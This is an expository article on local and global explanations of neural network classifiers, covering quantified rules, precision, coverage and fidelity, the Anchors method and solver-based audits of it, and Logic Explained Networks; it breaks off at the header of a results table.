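# Global and local explanations of neural networks: general rules and the inputs they are checked against

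## Explaining one input and stating a rule for many

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts on examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows, and people can't simply read them from the weights. AlexNet, an early image network, has 62 million weights. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a network produces its outputs. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that these explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or something that can be turned into them, stated in the vocabulary of the task. That vocabulary is words for a text classifier and might be colours, parts and objects for an image classifier.

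A local explanation accounts for the network's output on one specific input, such as one loan application. A global explanation describes the network's behaviour on a whole set of inputs, such as a class, a dataset or everything the network could ever receive. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) mentions an intermediate kind, which explains groups of examples such as the false positives of one class. Zhang and colleagues treat local and global as two ends of a scale, with semi-local explanations in between. It can be hard to place a heat map or a list of important features on that scale, but a logical formula is easier to place because a complete formula includes the set of inputs it applies to.

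Local and global explanations serve different people. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, start from a woman who asks why a bank has turned down her loan application. A useful answer is that her income is €50,000, and with €100,000 she would have got the loan. She is retired, and an applicant on the same salary who was just starting a promising career might have got a different answer. An auditor wants to know how the system treats applicants in general. The woman's answer can be true and still not show the auditor that a man on €50,000 would have got the loan, as he would in one version of the story. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which Zhang and colleagues cite, protects the applicant's right to contest an automated decision. The auditor's interest is closer to that of an engineer who must find failures before they do damage. According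 to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a justification of one decision does not explain how the system works in general, although a general explanation may help someone to understand the single decision.

### Inputs, concepts and quantifiers

Let $f$ be a classifier, a function that assigns each input one class from a fixed list, such as "truck", "car" or "boat". Let $a$ be one particular input, such as a photograph, and let $x$ stand for any input. A concept predicate $P$ is a true-or-false test for some human-readable property. For example, $P(x)$ might mean "x has wheels". The answer can come from a human annotator or from a calculation on the network's internal activations, and a rule that holds with one source may fail with the other.

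"x has wheels" becomes true or false only when x is replaced by a name, as in "a has wheels", or when a quantifier is put in front. "For every x in B, x has wheels" (in symbols, $\forall x \in B.\ P(x)$) is true if no member of the set B lacks wheels. "There is an x in B that has wheels" ($\exists x \in B.\ P(x)$) is true if at least one member has them. B is the domain of quantification, the set of inputs that "every" ranges over, and the truth of the sentence can depend on which inputs it contains. If B is a folder of truck photographs that all show wheels, the "every" sentence is true, but adding one picture of a boat makes it false.

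*GNU Aris* (2025), which describes a logic application for students, lists the rules for inferring quantified statements from statements about a named individual, and the reverse. From "for every x, P(x)", one may infer P(a) for any a. *The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (2024) gives the old example that all men are mortal, a single rule that licenses an unbounded number of inferences, one for each man. From P(a), one may infer "there is an x with P(x)". One may also infer "for every x, P(x)" from P(a), but only if a is arbitrary, which means that the argument for P(a) used no fact about a except its membership in the domain. Geometry proofs that begin "let ABC be a triangle" work this way. A photograph run through a network is not arbitrary in this sense, because the output depended on its particular pixels.

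### Four statements about a classifier

We can use these pieces to write four statements that people easily confuse when they say a network "calls it a truck because it has wheels".

- (a) The single instance: a has property P, and f(a) = c. In symbols, $P(a) \wedge f(a) = c$.
- (b) Sufficiency around a: every z that agrees with a on the features in S gets the output f(a). In symbols, $\forall z.\ [\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = a_i] \to f(z) = f(a)$.
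- (c) The class rule: every x in B with property P gets c. In symbols, $\forall x \in B.\ P(x) \to f(x) = c$.
- (d) The converse: every x in B that gets c has property P. In symbols, $\forall x \in B.\ f(x) = c \to P(x)$.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey of explanations with logical guarantees, uses a toy classifier small enough to list in full. It sorts animals into dolphins and others by four features: gills (yes or no), teeth (few or many), beak (yes or no) and length (3, 4 or 5), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible inputs. The classifier applies four rules in order. If the animal has gills, it is not a dolphin. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is a dolphin. Otherwise, if its length is 4, it is not a dolphin. Any remaining animal is a dolphin. This classifier is not a neural network, but the four statement forms do not depend on what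 computes f.

Let a be an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5. The classifier outputs "dolphin" for a, so "a has a beak, and f(a) is dolphin" is a true single instance. It would be a poor explanation, because none of the four lines uses the beak. A single instance shows only that a property and an output occurred together on one input, so it implies nothing about any other animal.

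For sufficiency around a, let S contain gills and length. Four of the 24 inputs agree with a on those two features (teeth and beak are free to vary), and all four get "dolphin". The values of gills and length in a are therefore a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. Both features are needed, because if either one may also vary, the inputs include an animal that the classifier rejects. Marques-Silva reserves the term "abductive explanation" for sets like this one, from which no feature can be dropped.

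With all 24 inputs as B, the class rule "every animal with gills gets 'not a dolphin'" is true, because the classifier rejects all twelve animals with gills. Its converse, "every animal that gets 'not a dolphin' has gills", is false, because the classifier also rejects two animals with no gills, few teeth and a length of 4, one with a beak and one without. A class rule gives a sufficient condition for the class, and its converse gives a necessary one. Some statements of the converse form are true here, for example that none of the fourteen rejected animals has many teeth and no gills. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) is about explanations close to this form, which describe a classifier's overall behaviour without naming an instance.

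### "Local" statements that begin with "every"

People usually describe sufficiency around a as local, which makes sense because the condition mentions a, but it also covers every input that agrees with a on the chosen features. The literature does not agree on the label. Marques-Silva classifies abductive explanations under local explanation problems and reserves "global" for formulas that mention only a class. Asher and colleagues report that the same kind of formula is "known as global" because it explains the output for any instance with those feature values. Both descriptions are accurate. In the dolphin example, replacing "agrees with a on gills and length" with "has no gills and a length of 5" gives an ordinary class rule that no longer mentions a, which was needed only to choose the conditions.

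So the label is not much help, and it seems better to ask of any explanation what B is. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, build this into their definitions. They define an explanation once, for a region A of the input space: it is a model of low complexity that approximates f on A about as well as any candidate model can. The explanation is global if A is the region on which people mean to use f. It is local if A is a ball of radius r around one input, that is, all inputs within distance r of it. Nothing else changes between the two. (Their definition tolerates some error inside A, so it is weaker than a strict "every", which one exception makes false.)

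The choice of B matters more clearly when inputs have more than four features. The number of configurations of k features with c values each is $c^k$, and *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) connects this growth with the burden on a reader's working memory. For a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of grey, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible inputs. "Every image" might mean every image in a particular test set, every photograph a camera could take, or every possible array of pixels, nearly all of which look like noise. A rule about all arrays has to hold for the noise as well, and Zhang and colleagues recall an experiment in which networks assigned unrecognisable pictures to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. If B is a dataset, it may cover too little of the input space. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* warns that a global explanation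 that fits a sparse sample may miss the true logic of f, because some interactions between features only show up once a substantial part of the input space has been observed. In its example, again about a loan, income may be an adequate explanation for one applicant but have little relevance globally if outcomes depend on income in combination with other things.

A stronger condition also quantifies over a. A set of features S must then suffice for every input: for every a, and every z that agrees with a on S, f(z) = f(a). In the dolphin example this takes gills, teeth and length, whereas gills and length were enough for the one animal. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) points out that this condition is strict, because any feature outside S must be redundant for every input. S therefore often includes nearly all the features, and is then not very informative. Even so, a global reason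 is not always harder to find than a local one. For some models the same work gives a polynomial-time method for finding a minimal global reason, although the local version is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient in all cases.

### What checking one input can do

Suppose someone proposes a class rule and runs one input from B through the network. The rule's "if" part, here the property P, is called its antecedent. In logic, "if P then Q" is shorthand for "not P, or Q", as Marques-Silva defines it, so there are three possible results. An input that satisfies the antecedent and gets the class c agrees with the rule. An input that satisfies the antecedent but gets another class is a counterexample. If the input fails the antecedent, the rule is true of it whatever the network outputs.

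A single counterexample refutes a strict rule, because the denial of "every x in B with P gets c" is "some x in B with P does not get c", and one example proves that. More agreeing inputs cannot repair the rule; one has to add a condition to the antecedent, shrink B, or replace "every" with "most". One example also suffices for a contrastive explanation, which Marques-Silva presents alongside abductive ones and which explains why an input did not get another class. For the animal above, one input that differs from a only in having a length of 4 is enough. The classifier rejects it, so changing the length alone can change the output.

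Agreement is much weaker evidence. Checks prove a class rule only if B is finite and somebody tries every member that satisfies the antecedent. The rule about gills takes twelve checks. Checking a rule about 28-by-28 images this way is infeasible, so without a mathematical argument that covers all the inputs together, the rule remains a generalisation from the images tried. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describe the same asymmetry in machine learning. In theory, a system would need to see every instance to learn "for every x, P(x)", but only one to learn that some x satisfies P. In practice, they write, a learning system has to generalise once it has adequate evidence and be ready to revise its conclusions. They would also not treat two "for every" statements from different samples as interchangeable, even if the wording is identical.

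Inputs for which a rule is true by default can be miscounted as support for it. A picture of a wooden rowing boat doesn't test the rule "every image with wheels and a metallic surface gets 'truck'", because the rule holds for that picture whether the network outputs "boat" or "truck". If no image in B has both wheels and feathers, the rule "every image with wheels and feathers gets 'truck'" is true of the entire dataset without being tested at all. Whether an input tests a rule also depends on the rule's direction. If the network labels a wooden cart "truck", the rule about wheels and metal is true of the cart by default, but the cart is a counterexample to the converse.

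### Precision, coverage and fidelity

The following numbers are invented. Someone has 300 images and a network that labels them, and checks two rules:

| | wheels and metallic → truck | wheels and text → truck |
|---|---|---|
| Images that satisfy the antecedent | 60 | 12 |
| Of these, images the network labels "truck" | 57 | 12 |
| Counterexamples | 3 | 0 |
| Precision | 95% | 100% |
| Coverage | 20% | 4% |
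| Images true by default | 240 | 288 |

Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the antecedent that also have the rule's output, which is 57 out of 60 for the rule about metal and 12 out of 12 for the other. Coverage is the share of inputs in B that satisfy the antecedent, which is 60 out of 300 and 12 out of 300. Precision is preferable to a plain count of the images on which the implication holds because it excludes the default cases, where the antecedent is false. A plain count would give the rule about metal 297 out of 300, or 99%, but 240 of those 297 images don't satisfy the antecedent and so provide no test of the rule. Coverage depends on B. If the 300 images came from a car park, the metal rule's coverage of 20% may be far too high for photographs in general.

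Both measures concern a rule for one class, and neither shows how much of the network's behaviour the rule leaves out. Fidelity shows this by measuring how often a rule or set of rules agrees with the network's output. Suppose the network in the invented example labels 90 of the 300 images "truck", and each rule is read as a complete description, so that an image is a truck if the antecedent holds and not a truck otherwise. The rule about metal then agrees with the network on 57 images inside its antecedent and 207 outside it, for a fidelity of 88%. The rule about text agrees on 12 and 210, for 74%, barely better than the 70% that the rule "nothing is a truck" would reach. A rule can have perfect precision and still be almost useless as a description of the whole network.

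The rule is checked against the network's output, not against the truth. If five of the 57 metallic images actually show buses, the network has misclassified them, but the rule still describes the network correctly. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb insist on this point. They write that early work on extracting rules from networks always reported fidelity but many later methods dropped it, so an explanation that seems excellent may not explain the network at all. They single out LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour near one input, and say it can have very low fidelity.

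As strict claims about these 300 images, both rules have been checked completely, and the rule about metal is false while the rule about text is true. Whether either rule will hold for a new image is less certain. The rule about metal failed three of its sixty tests, and the rule about text passed all of its tests but had only twelve. A confidence bound can express the added uncertainty from having fewer tests, provided the new image comes from the same source as the old ones. The counts in the table do not settle which rule to prefer. Someone who needs a rule with no exceptions has reason to choose the one about text, while someone who distrusts small samples has reason to choose the one about metal, whose failure rate is at least roughly known.

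## Anchors: a rule built around one input, with estimated precision

If only twelve of 300 images satisfy a rule, it can be tested only twelve times unless someone can make more images. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) generate many variants of one input, run them through the model and search for a short rule under which the output almost always stays the same. They call such a rule an anchor. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on neural networks, tree ensembles and translation systems.

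The same three researchers had earlier built LIME, which gives each feature of one input a weight for or against the output. The weights don't show which other inputs they apply to, a problem the researchers illustrate with two film reviews. In a review containing "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader might wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in a review containing "not good". The corresponding anchor is "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the output is 'positive'", and it makes no prediction for reviews that don't contain both words.

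### The definition

Let $x$ be the input, $f$ the model and $A$ a set of conditions that are true of $x$. The perturbation distribution $D$ is a recipe for generating variants $z$ of $x$, some more often than others, and $D(z|A)$ is the same recipe restricted to variants that satisfy $A$. The precision of $A$ is the share of these restricted variants that get the same output as $x$:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\right]$$

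$A$ is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. There are usually too many variants to try them all, so the method estimates precision from a sample and requires only that

$$P(\mathrm{prec}(A) \geq \tau) \geq 1 - \delta$$

with $\delta = 0.05$. The two numbers do different jobs. A precision of 95% allows one variant in twenty to get another output, while the 95% confidence concerns the risk that an unlucky sample made a worse rule look good enough. Coverage likewise refers to variants drawn from $D$.

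An anchor weakens the "every" of a sufficient reason to "at least 95%". $D$ replaces the set of inputs that "every" ranges over, and it also determines how much each input counts.

The method makes variants differently for each type of data. For text, it keeps the words named in $A$ and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, preferring words of similar meaning, so every variant has the same length as the original. For tables, it keeps the values that $A$ fixes and takes the others from a single row of a validation dataset. For images, it cuts the picture into patches of neighbouring pixels, keeps the patches in $A$ and covers the rest with another image. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that these pictures are unrealistic. Some showed parts of a beagle under water or in the sky, and the network still labelled them "beagle" with over 90% confidence.

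### The search, on a five-word review

Take the review "This movie is not bad", which the model labels "positive". The review is from the paper, but the precision figures below are invented. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every variant, and adds one condition at a time. The first round has five candidates, one for each word. Suppose the true precision is 0.75 for "not", 0.6 for "bad" and about 0.5 for the others.

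To find the best candidate rules with few calls to the model, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and can learn what each one pays only by playing it. Each candidate rule is a machine. A play consists of generating a variant that satisfies the rule and running it through the model, and the reward is 1 if the output is still "positive" and 0 if not. An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision. At each step it draws one variant for the candidate with the highest average so far and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the first candidate's lower bound comes within a tolerance (0.1 in the paper) of the second's upper bound. A clearly poor candidate, such as "this", therefore gets few samples.

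The full version is a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates after each round, because keeping only the best one would make an early mistake permanent. Here, all five words survive the first round, and the second round tries the ten possible pairs. Suppose "not" and "bad" together reach a precision of 0.98. The method then samples until the pair's lower bound is above 0.95, which makes it an anchor, or its upper bound is below 0.95, which rules it out. As a rough guide, 59 samples are enough for a single rule chosen in advance if every sample agrees, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Any disagreements increase the number needed.

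If several rules pass, the search returns the one with the highest coverage. It can also discard any candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions never increases coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, looked for the shortest anchor instead. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software for text still minimises length because shorter rules tend to cover more.

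The search always ends with some rule, because the rule that lists every feature of $x$ is trivially precise, but such a rule is of little use. In one of the paper's examples, a census record lies close to the model's decision boundary (the model gives a probability of 0.57 that the man earns over \$50,000), and the anchor needs nine of the record's twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases. The anchors for loans were shorter, such as "if the credit score is at most 649, the loan will go bad" for one applicant and "if the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between \$5,400 and \$10,000, it will be repaid" for another. These cut-offs come from dividing continuous values into ranges before the search. The Alan Turing Institute lists the arbitrary thresholds this may produce as one of the method's limitations.

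### Predicting the model with and without anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked the anchors on real data instead of generated variants. They trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets: adult (census records, to predict income above \$50,000), recidivism (people released from North Carolina prisons, to predict re-arrest) and lending (loans, to predict default). They built anchors for rows in a validation set and applied them to separate test rows. Where an anchor applied, the model gave the anchor's output 93.4% to 99.7% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and model. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every test row predicted the model's output correctly 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But for the neural networks, the average anchor applied to only 16.6% of the lending rows, 7.6% of the adult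 rows and 1.1% of the recidivism rows.

Then they ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. Each student saw ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then tried to predict its output on ten new rows. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Students who got anchors on one dataset got LIME on the other. In another task, students predicted a model's answers to questions about two photographs, 20 before seeing the explanation and 20 after. The students were told to predict only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

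The first number in each cell below is the percentage of attempted predictions that were correct, and the second is the percentage of inputs on which students attempted a prediction.

| | adult | recidivism | photo 1 | photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
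| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | | |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | | |

Anchors gave higher precision than LIME in four of the six comparisons, three of them by a wide margin after a single explanation. LIME was ahead by at most 2.5 points in the other two. Students with anchors also declined to predict far more often, mostly on inputs to which the anchor did not apply. On the adult data, students shown one anchor predicted roughly 43 of every 100 rows correctly, got none wrong and declined 57. Students shown one LIME explanation predicted roughly 61 correctly, got 28 wrong and declined 11. Whether anchors are better therefore depends on how much worse a wrong prediction is than none. Anchors were also quicker to use (13 seconds per prediction against 28.5 on the adult data), and 21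 of the 26 students preferred them. Each result comes from only about thirteen people, so the small differences are weak evidence.

### Auditing anchors with a solver

Test rows are a small part of the possible inputs. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked anchors against every possible combination of feature values. The models they explained were boosted trees, in which many small decision trees each add to the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. They translated the trees into a logical formula and gave it to a solver, a program that either finds an input that satisfies the anchor but gets another class or proves that none exists.

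Their small example classifies animals with seven trees, one for each class, and each tree tests a single feature. The model labels a pit viper "reptile", and the Anchors software returned the rule "if it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, it is a reptile". A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model labels it "amphibian". The score for "reptile" is 0.0290 if the animal is venomous and −0.0445 if not. The score for "amphibian" is −0.0547 if it has a tail and 0.0079 if not. The toad has neither venom nor a tail, so its score for "amphibian" is higher. The anchor includes neither of these features, but it does include hair and teeth, which no tree uses. The solver-based repair has six conditions (no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail), and no combination of the remaining features can change the output.

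On real data, the solver found a counterexample to 80.5% of the anchors for adult, 99.4% for recidivism and only 3.0% for lending. It also found one for 84.4% of the anchors on a dataset about criminal defendants and 99.7% on one about German credit applicants. LIME's explanations, read as rules in the same way, failed in 24.0% to 94.1% of cases, and neither method was clearly better. Many anchors were too short. For the German data they had 2.2 conditions on average, while a rule without counterexamples or unnecessary conditions needed 9.0.

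One counterexample among billions of inputs might not matter much, so the proportion of counterexamples is more informative. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated this proportion in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* for binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. These networks also translate into logical formulas. An approximate model counter estimates how many inputs satisfy the anchor and how many of those get the anchor's output. Dividing the second number by the first gives a precision in which every valid input counts equally. For 300 random inputs from each dataset, the precision that the Anchors software reported averaged over 0.99. The precision estimated by counting was lower by 0.34 on adult, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.13 on lending.

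Since anchors are meant to be local, Narodytska and colleagues repeated the count using only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor. The gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08. The counter's guaranteed error bound is loose, but earlier studies found a typical error of about 4%, too small to explain the gaps on the adult and recidivism datasets.

### Does the choice of distribution excuse the errors?

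Anchors can be defended on the grounds that it defines precision relative to $D$, as *Nothing Else Matters* had already done, and does not claim that a rule holds for every combination of feature values. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves write that it is unsurprising for local explanations to fail over the whole space.

The defence works against the first audit. By definition, a rule with 95% precision can have counterexamples, so finding one refutes only the reading that the rule holds for every input. For boosted trees on the recidivism data, the two standards give very different but compatible results. Average precision on real test rows was 94.8% in the 2018 experiments, while 99.4% of anchors had a counterexample in the solver audit, which used a somewhat different ensemble.

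The second audit is harder to dismiss because it measures a rate. But it gives every valid input the same weight, and in the unrestricted count any combination of values is valid, including a census record for a female "husband". The model's behaviour on such records might produce much of the gap. Restricting the count to a neighbourhood removes some of these records but still doesn't reproduce $D$. Neither audit ran a direct test, which would draw fresh variants from $D$ and check whether the precision falls short. The closest evidence favours Anchors. Precision on held-out rows was close to or above the threshold in all nine combinations of dataset and model, and *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports that all anchors in its experiments exceeded the 0.95 threshold for local precision.

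The claim seems roughly true as defined, but the user gets the rule without $D$. "If the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the output is 'positive'" reads like a class rule for reviews in general, and Ribeiro and colleagues encourage this reading when they describe the coverage of anchors as "extremely clear". The sentence "This film is not only bad but far too long" meets the rule's condition. But it is not a variant of "This movie is not bad", because it has more words, and the estimated precision doesn't measure how often the model would call such sentences positive.

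$D$ can also change while the rule's wording stays the same. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* notes that the official text software uses a different perturbation distribution from the one in the 2018 paper. For images, *GANchors* (2019) objects that the original method's composite pictures do not represent the model's training data, and uses generative models to produce more realistic ones. An anchor's precision may be 0.97 under one of these distributions and well below the threshold under another, so it would be better to report the distribution along with the rule.

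### Anchors in 2025 and 2026

Anchors is still widely used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as a common baseline for methods that assign weights to features. Recent work has made Anchors faster and found conflicts between its rules, but it still has the same statistical guarantee as in 2018.

Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw that two anchors with different outputs might apply to the same input. They thought this unlikely, and suggested that if it happened, the user should be alerted and the precision threshold perhaps raised. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, reproduced the 2018 experiments on the same three datasets with four types of model, generated anchors for the whole validation set and used a solver to look for such conflicts. They found conflicts in all twelve combinations of dataset and model. For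 the neural networks, the share of pairs of anchors with opposite outputs that could apply to the same input was 0.52% on recidivism, 1.07% on lending and 3.61% (3,212 pairs) on adult. The highest share was 9.38%, for logistic regression on lending. The solver excluded only logically incoherent inputs, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, so some of the conflicts may involve people who could not exist. If the rules allowed no exceptions, at least one in each conflicting pair would be false. Since they only need to hold 95% of the time, both may be correct, but someone who applies them to an input in the overlap gets two contradictory predictions.

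Speed is a more practical problem, since every candidate rule requires many calls to the model. *ReasonX* (2026), which reads its rules off a decision tree that imitates the model, was 10 to 100 times faster than anchors in its own comparison. The paper also found that raising the required precision made anchors longer and less general. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) store general rules from earlier inputs and adapt them to similar new inputs instead of starting each search from an empty rule. When they used the language model Llama 3 8B to classify film reviews, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 seconds to 59. Precision hardly changed, but coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4.

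Yu and colleagues set the confidence parameter $\delta$ to 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under the definition in both papers, a $\delta$ of 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule's precision reaches 0.95. The rules may well do better in practice, but two anchors with the same precision threshold can have very different levels of confidence. The 2018 paper left the method's sensitivity to such settings for future work.

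An anchor can be a starting point for an explanation with a stronger guarantee. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes how to add the fewest words needed to make a text explanation hold for every perturbation in a specified set. Ignatiev and colleagues similarly repair anchors for boosted trees so that they hold over the whole input space. Both methods need a logical description of the model, which Anchors does not, and the solver can be slow even for small models. Repairing an anchor for the German credit data took 8 seconds on average, and finding the shortest correct rule took 63, compared with 0.4 seconds for the original anchor.

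## Logic Explained Networks and covering formulas: class rules assembled from single inputs

Each anchor applies near one input, so it takes many anchors to describe how a network recognises a class. One simple way to combine explanations of single inputs is to join them with "or". Suppose a network labels one photograph "human" because it shows a nose and lips, and another because it shows feet, hair and ears. The combined rule is "if an image shows a nose and lips, or feet and hair and ears, the output is 'human'". This formula is in disjunctive normal form, which means that it joins conjunctions (conditions linked by "and") with "or". The example comes from *Logic Explained Networks* by Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021).

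The combined formula accounts for both photographs, but it also applies to every other image with a nose and lips, including a portrait bust that the network might label "statue". Joining explanations with "or" is easier than checking whether each one holds for inputs other than the one it was written for.

### Networks that take concepts as inputs

A Logic Explained Network is a neural network whose inputs are scores between 0 and 1 for named concepts. In hospital records, the concepts might be "stroke" and "high age". Photographs need an extra step, in which an image network estimates a score for each concept, such as "hooked bill", and the Logic Explained Network then predicts the class from those scores. The formula describes only the step from concepts to class. In the formula, "has a hooked bill" means that the image network gives "hooked bill" a score of at least 0.5, whether or not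 the bird has one. (The concepts have names before training starts, unlike in methods that use a network's own neurons as predicates.)

A formula with a hundred concepts is useless to a reader, so the training also pushes the network to rely on few of them. Ciravegna and colleagues compare three designs. The ψ network allows each neuron only a few incoming connections, usually between two and nine. The μ network measures the combined size of the weights leaving each concept and removes any concept whose value is below half of the largest. The ReLU network removes nothing. Its hidden neurons output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged, so once we know which neurons are active for an input, the calculation up to the output neuron is a single linear function. The weights of that function show which concepts matter for that input, and they may differ for other inputs.

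Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, make the concepts compete instead. For each class, they add up the absolute weights leaving concept $j$, call the sum $\gamma_j$, and turn these sums into shares:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

The shares add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest ones dominate. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus a multiple of the entropy $-\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$, which is zero if one concept has a share of 1 and highest if all the shares are equal. In a small test where the correct answer depended on only two of four features, a conventional penalty on the size of the weights left an irrelevant feature with a relative importance of 0.99, while the entropy penalty removed that feature.

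The formula leaves out every concept whose share is less than half of the largest share. The network only scales these concepts down, so it can still make some use of them.

After training, the extraction takes four steps. Run a dataset through the network and round every concept score and every output to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off. Delete the columns for the concepts that the formula leaves out. For each remaining row with output 1, write a conjunction that contains each concept if its value is 1 and its negation if its value is 0. Then join the different conjunctions with "or". In symbols, if $\varphi_c$ is the conjunction for sample $c$ and $S$ is the set of samples with output 1, the class formula is

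$$\varphi = \bigvee_{c \in S} \varphi_c$$

Barbiero and colleagues call the table of rounded rows an "empirical truth table". A normal truth table lists every combination of inputs once, but this one can repeat some combinations and omit others.

Ciravegna and colleagues then put a quantifier in front of the formula: for every $c$ in the concept space $C$, $c$ belongs to the class if and only if $\varphi(c)$ is true. "If and only if" combines a class rule with its converse. The quantifier covers the whole concept space, although training can enforce the equivalence only on the samples. Ciravegna and colleagues state that they assume the formula generalises to combinations of concepts that were not in the data.

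### XOR with and without one sample

XOR is the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*, use it to demonstrate their software. They train a network on all four possible inputs and extract the formula for output 1:

| Input $(c_1, c_2)$ | Network's output | Conjunction |
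|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | |
| (0, 1) | 1 | $\neg c_1 \wedge c_2$ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | $c_1 \wedge \neg c_2$ |
| (1, 1) | 0 | |

Joining the two conjunctions gives $(\neg c_1 \wedge c_2) \vee (c_1 \wedge \neg c_2)$, which is XOR. Inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1 give the same result because they are rounded. For example, (0.2, 0.7) becomes (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.3) becomes (1, 0).

If we delete the sample (1, 0) and extract the formula again from the same trained network, the table loses its third row and the formula shrinks to $\neg c_1 \wedge c_2$. The network still outputs 1 for (1, 0), where the shortened formula is false, so it is no longer true that for every $c$ the output is 1 if and only if the formula holds. Checking the formula against the three remaining samples can't reveal the mistake, because it fits all of them.

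Deleting the sample before training leads to the same short formula, provided the network learns the other three samples correctly. But then no training sample determines what the network should output for (1, 0). The formula describes the network perfectly if that output happens to be 0 and is wrong if it is 1. "For every $c$" therefore means "for every $c$ in the data", plus an assumption about the rest.

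When the network still outputs 1 for (1, 0), the class rule "if $\neg c_1 \wedge c_2$, the output is 1" can remain true, because every input that rounds to (0, 1) may still get output 1. Only the converse fails. However, rounding can make the class rule itself fail. An input of (0.45, 0.55) also rounds to (0, 1), and a network whose output changes gradually might output 0 for it. Leaving out a concept has a similar effect, because it merges inputs that the network may distinguish. In either case, the conjunction would still enter the formula, since the extraction collects rows with output 1 and ignores identical rows with output 0.

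Barbiero and colleagues use a partial safeguard. They rank the conjunctions by how many samples each one explains, then add them to the formula one at a time as long as its accuracy on a separate validation set improves. A conjunction that is true of many samples from other classes should lower the accuracy and be left out. But the procedure can also leave out a rare conjunction that describes the network correctly.

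Two concepts give only four combinations to check. One of the papers' datasets has 108 concepts for birds, which allow $2^{108}$ combinations (about $3 \times 10^{32}$), but only 11,788 photographs. Most combinations will never occur, since a bill can't have every shape at once, for example, but the formula still applies to them.

In one experiment on handwritten digits, the task is to decide whether a digit is even, using ten concepts, one for each digit. In the formula Ciravegna and colleagues give for a μ network, a digit is even if it is not one, three, five, seven or nine. The formula for a ReLU network lists five cases, such as "two, and none of the other nine digits". The two formulas agree whenever exactly one digit scores at least 0.5. If an unclear image leaves all ten scores below 0.5, the μ network's formula gives "even" and the ReLU network's gives "not even". The formulas disagree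 on 27 of the 1,024 possible combinations of true and false concepts. Each may describe its own network correctly, but a test set of clear digits cannot show whether it does.

### How well the extracted formulas match the networks

The two papers use the same four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients will die, from a database of 32,536 people; identifying electoral democracies, from political indicators covering 202 countries since 1789; deciding whether a handwritten digit is even; and recognising 200 species of birds. Each cell below shows the formula's fidelity and its accuracy against the true labels, both in percent, followed by its number of terms. All values are averaged over several splits into training and test data.

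| | μ network | ReLU network | Entropy-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
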